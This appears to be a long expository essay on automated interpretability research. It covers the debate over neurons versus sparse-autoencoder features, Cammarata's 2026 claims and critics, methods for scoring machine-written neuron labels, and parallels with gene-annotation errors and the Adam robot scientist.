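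Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*, based a general criticism of AI on cases like this. They argued that the hard part of discovery is turning raw observations into a representation that keeps only what is relevant. BACON's developers had done that part themselves, with the benefit of hindsight. Chalmers and colleagues also doubted that one program could prepare the representation and another do the reasoning, because people keep revising what they consider relevant as they think.

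Simon and Langley's side had several answers. In one, *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon (1990) gave 14 students the two columns of numbers without saying what the numbers represented. Four found the law, using searches much like BACON's. Most of the students failed, so the search is a real part of the work, but the students had received the same help as the program.

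A later version, BACON.4, is a better answer because it could define new quantities. It received a list of batteries and wires, identified only by name, and the current that each combination produced. It then assigned each wire a number that behaved like conductance and each battery one that behaved like voltage, and arrived at Ohm's law. People had still chosen current as the quantity to measure. Langley (2000), in *The Computational Support of Scientific Discovery*, reviewed published computer-aided discoveries and described how people had framed the problems, designed the representations and picked out the useful results. He regarded this as a sensible division of labour. That is a fair defence of the programs, but on his account people were choosing the units.

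### Why the field moved from neurons to features

An interpretability researcher has much better data than Kepler did, since every number in the network is available without measurement error. But the researcher still has to choose which quantities to analyze. Neurons are the obvious choice because they are already there. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three reasons why researchers abandoned them: single neurons often fire on several unrelated inputs, the way a model represents a concept seems to change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons.

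A well-known example of the first problem comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons, 4e:55, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) discussed such neurons in *Zoom In*, along with a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. Superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated features in the same ones, could explain both.

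Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI in the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

SAEs were a natural remedy if superposition was the problem, and by 2024 Anthropic was training them on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. According to a passage from that work quoted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, the work is based on the superposition hypothesis and the linear representation hypothesis. Under the latter, each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

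In its basic form, training an SAE means choosing the dictionary D and the short list of active features z to minimize

‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations h. The second penalizes the use of many features at once. A researcher sets the number of dictionary entries and λ, which controls the balance between the two terms. Nothing in the formula depends on what the network does with h afterwards, so an SAE can score very well with units that the network does not use.

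Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, found a case where the sparsity penalty produces strange units. An SAE may have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Since "short" always begins with S, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the S information into the "short" feature. The first feature then means "begins with S, except for 'short'". This helps minimize the SAE's training loss, but a network is unlikely to represent spelling this way.

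The dictionaries are also unstable. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For a dictionary of 131,000 entries on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features recurred. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second SAE on the entries of a first one, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a feature can be split into smaller ones like this, it is hard to call either the original feature or its parts the network's own units.

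The amount lost in reconstruction is also a problem. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's version usually makes a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means replacing activations in several layers at once. Leo Gao, another SAE researcher, basically agreed with Bushnaq. Neel Nanda also thought the claim seemed true, though he found the conversion into computing power difficult and guessed that SAEs could still be useful.

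His team at Google DeepMind then tested whether SAEs were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). Ordinary linear probes, trained directly on the activations, did almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompts not in their training data. Probes that used SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts. This counts against the view that SAE features are the model's real concepts, because real concepts should carry over to new data better than an arbitrary direction does. The team lowered the priority of SAE research, as part of the broader move away from reverse-engineering that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that December.

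### Cammarata looks again

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's automated project, now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026 he published an online essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which he argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable building blocks and that he and others had misread the classic evidence against them. He calls this a working hypothesis.

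Cammarata began with the neuron for cats and cars. Researchers had studied it through feature visualization, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images contained so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detected. A Chinese news report, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes two changes that Cammarata's team made. They kept the algorithm close to the activations that real images produce, and they looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. The neuron turned out to detect V shapes. Foxes' faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and the spray from a fireboat excite it, and round things suppress it. This is a better explanation than "cats or cars" because it replaces two unrelated categories with one feature and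 covers images that the old description would have got wrong.

Cammarata has similarly revised his interpretation of the circuit with the car and dog neurons. He had taken it to show a network storing a car feature among dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back out, but he now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the team used automated agents to help trace the connections and ablate them one at a time. The "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and they pass this information to the circuits that classify cars as well as dogs. This was the only circuit of its kind that *Zoom In* showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published since.

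Two reinterpreted examples would not be enough to overturn a theory, but he also retrained the model. InceptionV1's last layer had been notoriously unreadable. He added ordinary architectural improvements, developed since then to help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than mixing unrelated things, so one neuron might stand for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a separate neuron for each.

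In the most extreme version, according to 高, the team cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by mixing unrelated features, this one should have done so. Instead, one neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to round shapes. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer. But early layers of image models mostly detect lines, curves and textures, which are easy to merge into sensible groups. Making the same cut in a late layer, where a network has to distinguish objects such as violins and spaniels, would be a harder test. The smaller versions of the whole model are some evidence that the result would be the same there.

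Cammarata attributes most of the neurons that still look mixed to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron's function expands to related functions, and then from those to others. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated functions.

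A chain like this could be too easy to find. Almost any two topics can be connected by a few plausible steps, and 高 gives an example that runs from rapeseed flowers through yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. If any mixture could count as recursive generalization, the idea would explain nothing. The best safeguard is to watch neurons during training and check that the steps occur in the claimed order. Cammarata says he has done this and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, including in the least readable neurons of the original InceptionV1. A stricter test would be to have people also look for chains between randomly paired topics, and count how often they succeed.

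Neurons in language models such as Qwen3-32B can have positive or negative activations, and the essay counts the two signs, or poles, separately because they often do different things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The 90% figure drew the most attention. He adds a long note on how much these figures depend on definitions. If an audit includes weak activations, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds to MAGA hats and to people around him, and someone has to decide whether this is one job or several. Tools can also miscount. One tool looked only at the preceding text, so a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have extra, unrelated jobs until the team noticed that the next word in many of those cases was "boat".

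If Cammarata is right, automating interpretability becomes simpler. Researchers who use SAEs have to train a second model, and then can't be sure whether an odd result comes from the network or from the SAE. He would prefer them to study neurons directly, follow data through the circuits and run experiments "at agentic scale", with many research agents proposing and testing explanations. He expects this to look like the rapid, routine work of an established science.

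### How much of the network is readable?

The essay spread quickly and drew some very enthusiastic reactions, but some researchers objected to it. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes their objections from an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and complained that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), he also objected that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

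Potts's first objection is partly fair, since Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is less fair as a criticism of the retrained models, which are experiments that other people can repeat. Hilton's figure and the 90% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Cammarata counts neurons whose job someone can state, while Hilton's figure is for how much of the model's working people understand, which also requires knowing how the neurons combine. Even the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified explain only part of one narrow behaviour. Readable neurons would make the model easier to understand, but people would still have to work out how they combine.

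Even if every neuron had a single function, superposition could persist elsewhere in the network. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. Qwen3-32B's roughly 1.6 million MLP neurons all add to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. At most 5,120 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' contributions must overlap. Anyone who wants to know what the residual stream contains at a given point still needs a way to separate those contributions.

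In November, a study by Shone and Dunlap on Anthropic's alignment blog supported Cammarata's claims about language models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An earlier automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. These findings at least partly answer all three of the old reasons for abandoning neurons as the unit of description. The answer to the first is limited, because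 a neuron that rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once might still contribute them on different occasions.

Others doubt that readable neurons make a model readable. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. The method keeps only the most active neurons, sets the rest to zero and allows the model's prediction error to rise by 2.9%. It comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons, about 1.3 million in total, that it needs nearly 290,000 per token, about twenty times as many as the smallest.

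Nobody could follow an explanation with 290,000 parts, even if each part were clear. An explanation of one behaviour might need far fewer, since this measure is meant to preserve everything the model does with the token. But the trend with size is evidence against the idea that better models will be simpler to explain.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts the Goodfire researchers used. A neuron might look simple on ordinary prose and behave quite differently on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, or on attempts to make it break its rules. Safety researchers care most about unusual situations like these. The proposed minimum test is sensible: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt.

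According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata replied to his critics by acknowledging that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the good news was limited and not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. This puts him closer to Hilton's position than the essay's title suggests. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. With money at stake, independent replications of the retrained InceptionV1 would be especially valuable.

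### What the automated work took for granted

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers automated a great deal of work that relied on the decision to stop using neurons as units. OpenAI's project had produced low scores for most neurons, but a low score can mean either that the neuron is a bad unit or that its description is bad. The project could not distinguish between the two, and many people took the result as evidence about neurons. SAE pipelines then started from the dictionary. Labeling dictionary entries with a language model can show that one entry is hard to describe, but not that a different set of units would have been better.

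A person, Cammarata, reopened the question. According to 高, he had noticed that neurons looked clearer each time the visualization tools improved, and he began to suspect that the tools were making them look messy. Agents then did some of the tracing and ablation that tested this suspicion. Nobody had asked machines to question their units, so this case doesn't show that they can't. BACON.4 invented terms that its developers had not put in the table, and an SAE is a machine that proposes units. Both lacked a way to judge whether the whole vocabulary suited the problem. Researchers scored SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, and the SAEs did well without finding a stable set of features.

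A fairer test would give research agents several vocabularies for the same network, not only neurons and SAE features, and compare how long the resulting explanations have to be and how well they predict the effects of new interventions. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects evidence that models represent days of the week and months as loops, and historical years as smooth curves. A loop needs at least two dimensions, so an SAE that gives each feature a single direction tends to break it into pieces and lose the order of the days. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of DeepMind's interpretability team, had already questioned whether a list of features is the right kind of description.

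Such a contest may have no overall winner. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's CTO, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will need different tools for different parts of a transformer. He considers MLPs fairly tractable already, but expects the residual stream to need multidimensional features and attention to need a method that takes apart the network's parameters. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) describes a more basic difficulty, the lack of a clear ontology of computation in neural networks. Researchers have no agreed rule for where one circuit ends and the next begins. An agent can compare vocabularies once someone has decided what a good description should do, but that decision may differ between someone auditing a single dangerous behaviour and someone trying to map the entire model.

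## Labelling neurons and features by the million

Most researchers roughly agree that a good description of a single neuron or SAE feature should let a reader predict when its activation will be high. A language model can make these predictions, so nobody has to check each description by hand. OpenAI labelled every neuron of a language model this way in 2023, and others have since labelled millions of SAE features. Finding out how much the labels explain has been harder.

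### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model that Wang and colleagues had studied. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out their procedure, which has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the five text excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, each 64 tokens long, and writes a short explanation of what activates it.
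2. GPT-4 receives only this explanation and some excerpts without their activations. It simulates the neuron by predicting its activation on every token, as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the simulated and the real activations. This is the explanation score.

If the real activations are aᵢ, with average ā, and the simulated ones are sᵢ, with average s̄, the score is

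Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

A simulation that rises and falls exactly with the neuron scores 1, and one unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. Here is an example with invented activations for a short sentence and two possible explanations:

| | We | met | on | Monday | and | again | in | June | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | |
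| Simulated from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Simulated from "days and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.93 |

For "days of the week", the averages are 1.5 and 1.25, the top of the fraction is 65, and the bottom is √(62 × 87.5), or about 73.7. The explanation misses "June" and still scores 0.88. Both scores would be the same even if the neuron never fired on "Tuesday", because the sentence doesn't contain that word.

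Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on either five random excerpts or a mixture of five random excerpts and five that strongly activate the neuron. The mixture makes the scores less noisy but favours explanations that fit the strongest activations.

Most of the explanations scored badly. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, the average score was 0.15, and scores were lower in later layers. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were often too broad and were worse than human-written ones, which also scored low. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. *NeuronScope* (2026) has since outperformed methods that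 write an explanation in one pass by using a similar loop with several agents.

The score also depends on which model is the simulator. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) took 400 of these neurons, kept GPT-4's explanations and used another model, Jev, as the simulator. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 had, a noticeable difference when the average is about 0.15. But when the comparison used only the ranking of the activations, the two simulators did about equally well.

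OpenAI also said clearly that the method describes a neuron only by the text that activates it. A neuron that fires on full stops might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The same label would fit both, so an engineer could use it to predict when the neuron fires on new inputs and still know very little about what would happen if she switched the neuron off.

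### An audit of the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that even explanations with scores as high as 0.8 were unreliable. They sampled 300 of these explanations and treated each as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. To find cases where the neuron should have fired but did not, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To find the opposite error, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them.

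On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the cases that its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the cases in which the neuron fired. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in another about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues use an example to show how the explanation score can miss such errors. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The strongly activating excerpts all contain "2000", so only the five random excerpts could reveal the mistake. If a fraction p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or about 5p for small p. With p at 0.1%, the scoring would catch this error in about one such neuron out of 200.

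Among the 300 explanations, the original score had almost no correlation with accuracy in the audit (−0.1). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because every original score was between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to shrink when one quantity hardly varies.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses the neurons to represent the concepts in their labels. For example, the model can complete "The year after Y is" with the right year. If it uses a neuron labelled "years" to represent Y, then copying that neuron's activation from a run with one year into a run with another should change the answer. They found little or no causal effect across tasks of this kind.

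This result is stronger evidence about single neurons than about their labels. Changing a fact usually takes many neurons, so a correctly labelled neuron could have almost no effect alone. The audit was also strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. If weak activations hardly affect the model, some of the errors the audit found were harmless. But an auditor who relied on the labels to find everything in the model related to dates would still have missed a great deal.

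### Cheaper scores

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which gets expensive when an SAE has millions of features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) replaces simulation with easier tasks. In detection, a judge model reads the label and a set of excerpts and predicts which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the excerpts have some tokens marked, and the judge predicts whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. Scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each with Llama 70B cost about $590 by detection and $680 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation.

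The two scores miss different things. Suppose a feature fires on the word "bank" only in texts about rivers. The label "the word bank" would do well on fuzzing, because it picks out the right token, but worse on detection, because the judge would wrongly predict that the feature also fires in texts about money. The label "texts about rivers" could do well on detection without identifying the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. On 81 labels, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, compared with 0.60 for simulation, which takes more compute.

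They also found that the choice of examples shapes the labels. Labels based on a feature's strongest activations tend to be short and specific but fail on its weaker ones. Using the whole range can produce labels so broad that they mean little. A researcher who both writes and scores labels on the strongest examples won't notice that the labels fail on weaker ones, and many earlier projects did roughly this.

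Like simulation, detection and fuzzing consider only what activates a feature. One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description. To find such cases, Paulo and colleagues devised intervention scoring. The subject model writes text with and without the feature turned up, and the score is how much more probable a judge finds the label after reading the altered text than after reading the normal text. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average. So some features that look uninterpretable are easy to describe by their effect on the output.

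### Good labels for untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Their standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from interpretability, where several popular methods produce plausible explanations of networks whose connection strengths are random. An untrained network has learned nothing, so it is a useful control for any method meant to reveal what a network has learned.

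Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used this control on SAE labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and judged labels for 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, but the smallest randomized models scored relatively low. A second control, which gave a word a different random input each time it occurred, scored close to chance, so the judge was not simply approving everything.

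The labels for the random networks were probably correct. Text already has structure, because any given word is absent from most sentences, and a random network preserves much of this structure from layer to layer. An SAE can then find a feature that fires on one word, and a label naming that word will predict very well when the feature fires. Heap and colleagues confirmed that features of the random networks tended to fire on only one or a few distinct tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if the network were forming more abstract concepts. The average scores did not show this difference.

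So a label can score highly by describing the text rather than anything the network learned. SAEs trained on real models may still find more than this, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim otherwise.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized the SAE and kept the trained network. Their SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The result is less damaging to SAEs because the partly random ones could still learn. In one version, each dictionary entry had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free for learning. But the scores are too crude to tell a good dictionary from a mediocre one.

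### Goodfire's labels for Qwen

In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues published a study of the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. The layers of this mixture-of-experts model contain many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. They asked how many neuron activations matter, whether each neuron has only a few functions, and whether a short description can predict what a neuron does.

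For each token, the team set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. The team also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The small rise in loss shows that a label can leave out most weak activations and still cover most of what matters to the model's predictions, at least on the kind of text used. The experiment doesn't test the labels, because no one used them to predict its outcome.

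The 92.2% figure excludes a shared expert that is active on every token. According to inneratom-ai, the team kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts but left the shared expert untouched, so the model kept about 18% of its active neurons overall. Ranking all of these neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%, with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. The model therefore does rely on a small share of its neurons for each token, though more than the 7.8% kept in the selected experts.

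To find out what the neurons do, Tigges and colleagues traced which neurons drive each one and which use its output. Most neurons had a single function, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect, but some had several unrelated functions. Research agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a judge model used in three ways.

In the detection test, the judge could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternatives were random text. This meets only an easy form of the test of prediction on new inputs. A description as vague as "something to do with dates" might be enough to separate passages about Monday from random ones. Separating them from passages about Tuesday or March would be much harder, and Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations failed on cases like these.

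Even if the judge is right 95% of the time, most of its predictions that a neuron fired can be wrong when the neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. In 1,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag about one and wrongly flag about 50. Someone using such a neuron's label to search a large collection of text would therefore find mostly false alarms.

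The judge simulated the neuron by predicting its activations token by token, in the range where it fires strongly. The team compared the damage from removing the neuron with the damage that remained when the simulated activations replaced it. The simulation undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. For example, if removing a neuron did ten units of damage and at most eight could be undone, the simulation would have undone about 5.8.

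This is the strongest of the three results because it weights errors by how much they matter to the model. A label that got thousands of unimportant activations right and a few crucial ones wrong would score badly. The result partly meets the test of predicting interventions. The judge predicted the activations well enough for the rest of the model to use them, but did not have to predict what the model would do with them. A label could therefore pass without mentioning the neuron's effect on the output, as with the neuron that contributes the name "John".

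A model given only descriptions of neurons could write passages that made those neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore pass a more demanding test of prediction on new inputs, since the passages lie outside the observed range. In Woodward's terms, this also shows that changing the input as a description suggests can control the activation. It does not show that the description is complete, because a neuron that fires on both violins and tax law would pass with a description that mentioned only violins.

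The study gives less support on the other two tests. Its neuron descriptions are still mostly unconnected labels, though the circuits the team traced begin to connect them. On transfer, the labels come from a single model, and inneratom-ai tested only the sparsity result on others. In two other mixture-of-experts models, it found that neurons looked unusually selective only when measured on the tokens the router sent them. Sorting tokens with a standard clustering algorithm gave almost the same result, so some of the apparent clarity in those models came from the sorting. This may complicate Goodfire's result, but nobody has yet repeated the check on the Qwen model it used, where the choice of expert depends less on which token it is.

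The earlier criticisms apply to these results to different degrees. An untrained network could probably do well on detection and on writing new text if its neurons responded to particular words. It could not reproduce the 73% result because, as Heap and colleagues point out about a related measure, a randomized model predicts text so badly that there is no useful performance to lose or restore. Huang and colleagues' figures describe explanations that GPT-4 wrote from five excerpts, so they are a poor guide to how accurate the new labels are. Their method is still useful. The obvious next step is to run it on Goodfire's labels with near misses in place of random text, and to include the jailbreaks and gibberish that testingthewaters asked about.

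Some independent evidence suggests that neurons are better units than the 2023 scores implied. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons partly by their automated descriptions. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but less well than classifiers trained for the job. Paulo and colleagues, however, had found that even the most active neurons scored well below SAE features. Their labels came from a model that read a fixed set of examples. Having Goodfire's agents label both neurons and SAE features from the same model would show whether better labelling has closed the gap.

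### What happened to gene databases

Biologists started labelling by machine long before interpretability researchers did. Sequencing identifies new proteins far faster than laboratories can find out what they do, so biologists usually look for a similar protein that already has a label and copy that label. This often works because similar proteins tend to have similar functions, but a small difference can make an enzyme carry out a different reaction.

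Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often the labels were wrong. They chose 37 enzyme families that experiments had characterized well, and checked 7,255 sequences labelled as members against what was known about each family, including the parts of the protein needed for its function. In three databases that relied mostly on automated labels, average error rates ranged from 3% to over 60% depending on the broader group of enzymes. In Swiss-Prot, where human curators assign labels using published experiments, the rate was close to zero for most families. The audit's classifications were correct for 26 of the 27 proteins that laboratories later characterized.

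The databases had also become less accurate. Among the relevant sequences submitted to one large archive, the share with a wrong label rose from almost zero in 1993 to about 40% in 2005. Copying seems to have been one cause. The archive listed one protein as a mandelate racemase, though its sequence indicated a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven very similar proteins had the same wrong label. When Schnoes and colleagues later looked up 111 of the mislabelled sequences, only three had corrected labels. Many records did not include the source of a label, so there was no way to carry a correction over to the copies.

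About 85% of the errors were labels more specific than the evidence supported. A program might have had good evidence that a protein belonged to a large group of related enzymes, but not for the exact reaction it was said to catalyse. A later laboratory study of a different class of enzymes suggests the problem extended beyond those families. *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* tested 122 representative sequences and inferred that at least 78% of the class might have the wrong label.

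Manual curation worked but was slow. Swiss-Prot remained far smaller than the automated databases and over-represented proteins that many scientists already studied. It also contained some errors, including a soybean protein label that an experiment had contradicted. Schnoes and colleagues recommended more curation and two less laborious measures, which were to label each protein only as specifically as the evidence allows and to attach a code showing the kind of evidence behind the label.

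Neuron labels spread errors somewhat differently, because the labelling model normally looks at each neuron's own activations instead of copying from a neighbour. But if one model writes all the labels, its tendencies affect all of them, and people reuse labels without checking them. On Neuronpedia, a public database of features, the explanation for one feature of Qwen3.5-4B consists of the labelling model's working notes, which begin "Let's analyze the provided lists to find a pattern". *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses existing machine-written labels to classify the neurons that are active when a model processes moral questions. It states that nobody verified the individual labels on the prompts it used.

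Interpretability researchers can test labels much more easily than biologists can. Testing an enzyme takes laboratory work, while testing a feature's label by detection costs about half a cent at Paulo and colleagues' prices. Nobody can curate millions of neuron labels by hand, but a researcher whose conclusion depends on fifty of them can retest all fifty on the prompts she is studying. An evidence code could then record for later users whether a label had passed only a comparison with random text, or also a test with near misses and an intervention.

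## Designing and running the experiments

A researcher can decide in advance how to test a label for a single neuron, but working out an unknown mechanism usually takes a series of experiments, each chosen in light of earlier results. Biologists automated such a series in the 2000s with Adam, a robot that studied yeast. Language-model agents now run similar experiments on neural networks, which are much easier to experiment on than yeast. They usually propose sensible hypotheses, but they often choose tests that can't separate the right hypothesis from a similar wrong one, or misread the results.

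### Adam and the orphan enzymes

Ross King and his colleagues at Aberystwyth University in Wales built Adam, an automated laboratory, to find out what yeast genes do. It was about the size of an office cubicle and contained robot arms, incubators, a freezer full of yeast strains, and instruments that measured growth by how much light passed through each culture. Adam went into service at the end of 2005 and could set up 1,000 experiments a day, each typically running for four days, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010).

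Adam looked for the genes that encode yeast's orphan enzymes. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and these are enzymes that biologists believe yeast has but haven't matched to a gene. The robot's software included a logical model of yeast metabolism, written as a network with small molecules as nodes and enzymes as the links between them. A program could use this model to deduce whether yeast without a given enzyme could still turn its nutrients into everything it needs to grow.

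Adam formed its hypotheses by abduction, which means inferring a fact that would explain what one already knows. The project's *Supporting Online Material* describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Find reactions in the model that have no known gene and whose loss should interfere with growth.
2. Look up genes that encode the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search the yeast genome for genes with similar sequences.
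4. Hypothesize that each of these yeast genes encodes the orphan enzyme.

One such enzyme, 2-aminoadipate transaminase, helps yeast make the amino acid lysine. Adam's database contained a single gene for it, from the brown rat. Three yeast genes resembled the rat gene, so Adam formed three hypotheses. Up to this point, the reasoning was the same as the label-copying that filled the protein databases with errors, but Adam then tested its hypotheses.

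If a gene encodes the enzyme, yeast without that gene should respond unusually when fed a molecule from a nearby step in the pathway. Adam therefore grew normal yeast and yeast without the gene, each with and without the added molecule, in 24 copies of each combination. It then tested whether the molecule changed the growth of the two strains differently. Biologists had already found the genes whose loss has obvious effects, so the remaining differences were small. Adam used machine-learning classifiers to decide whether they were real.

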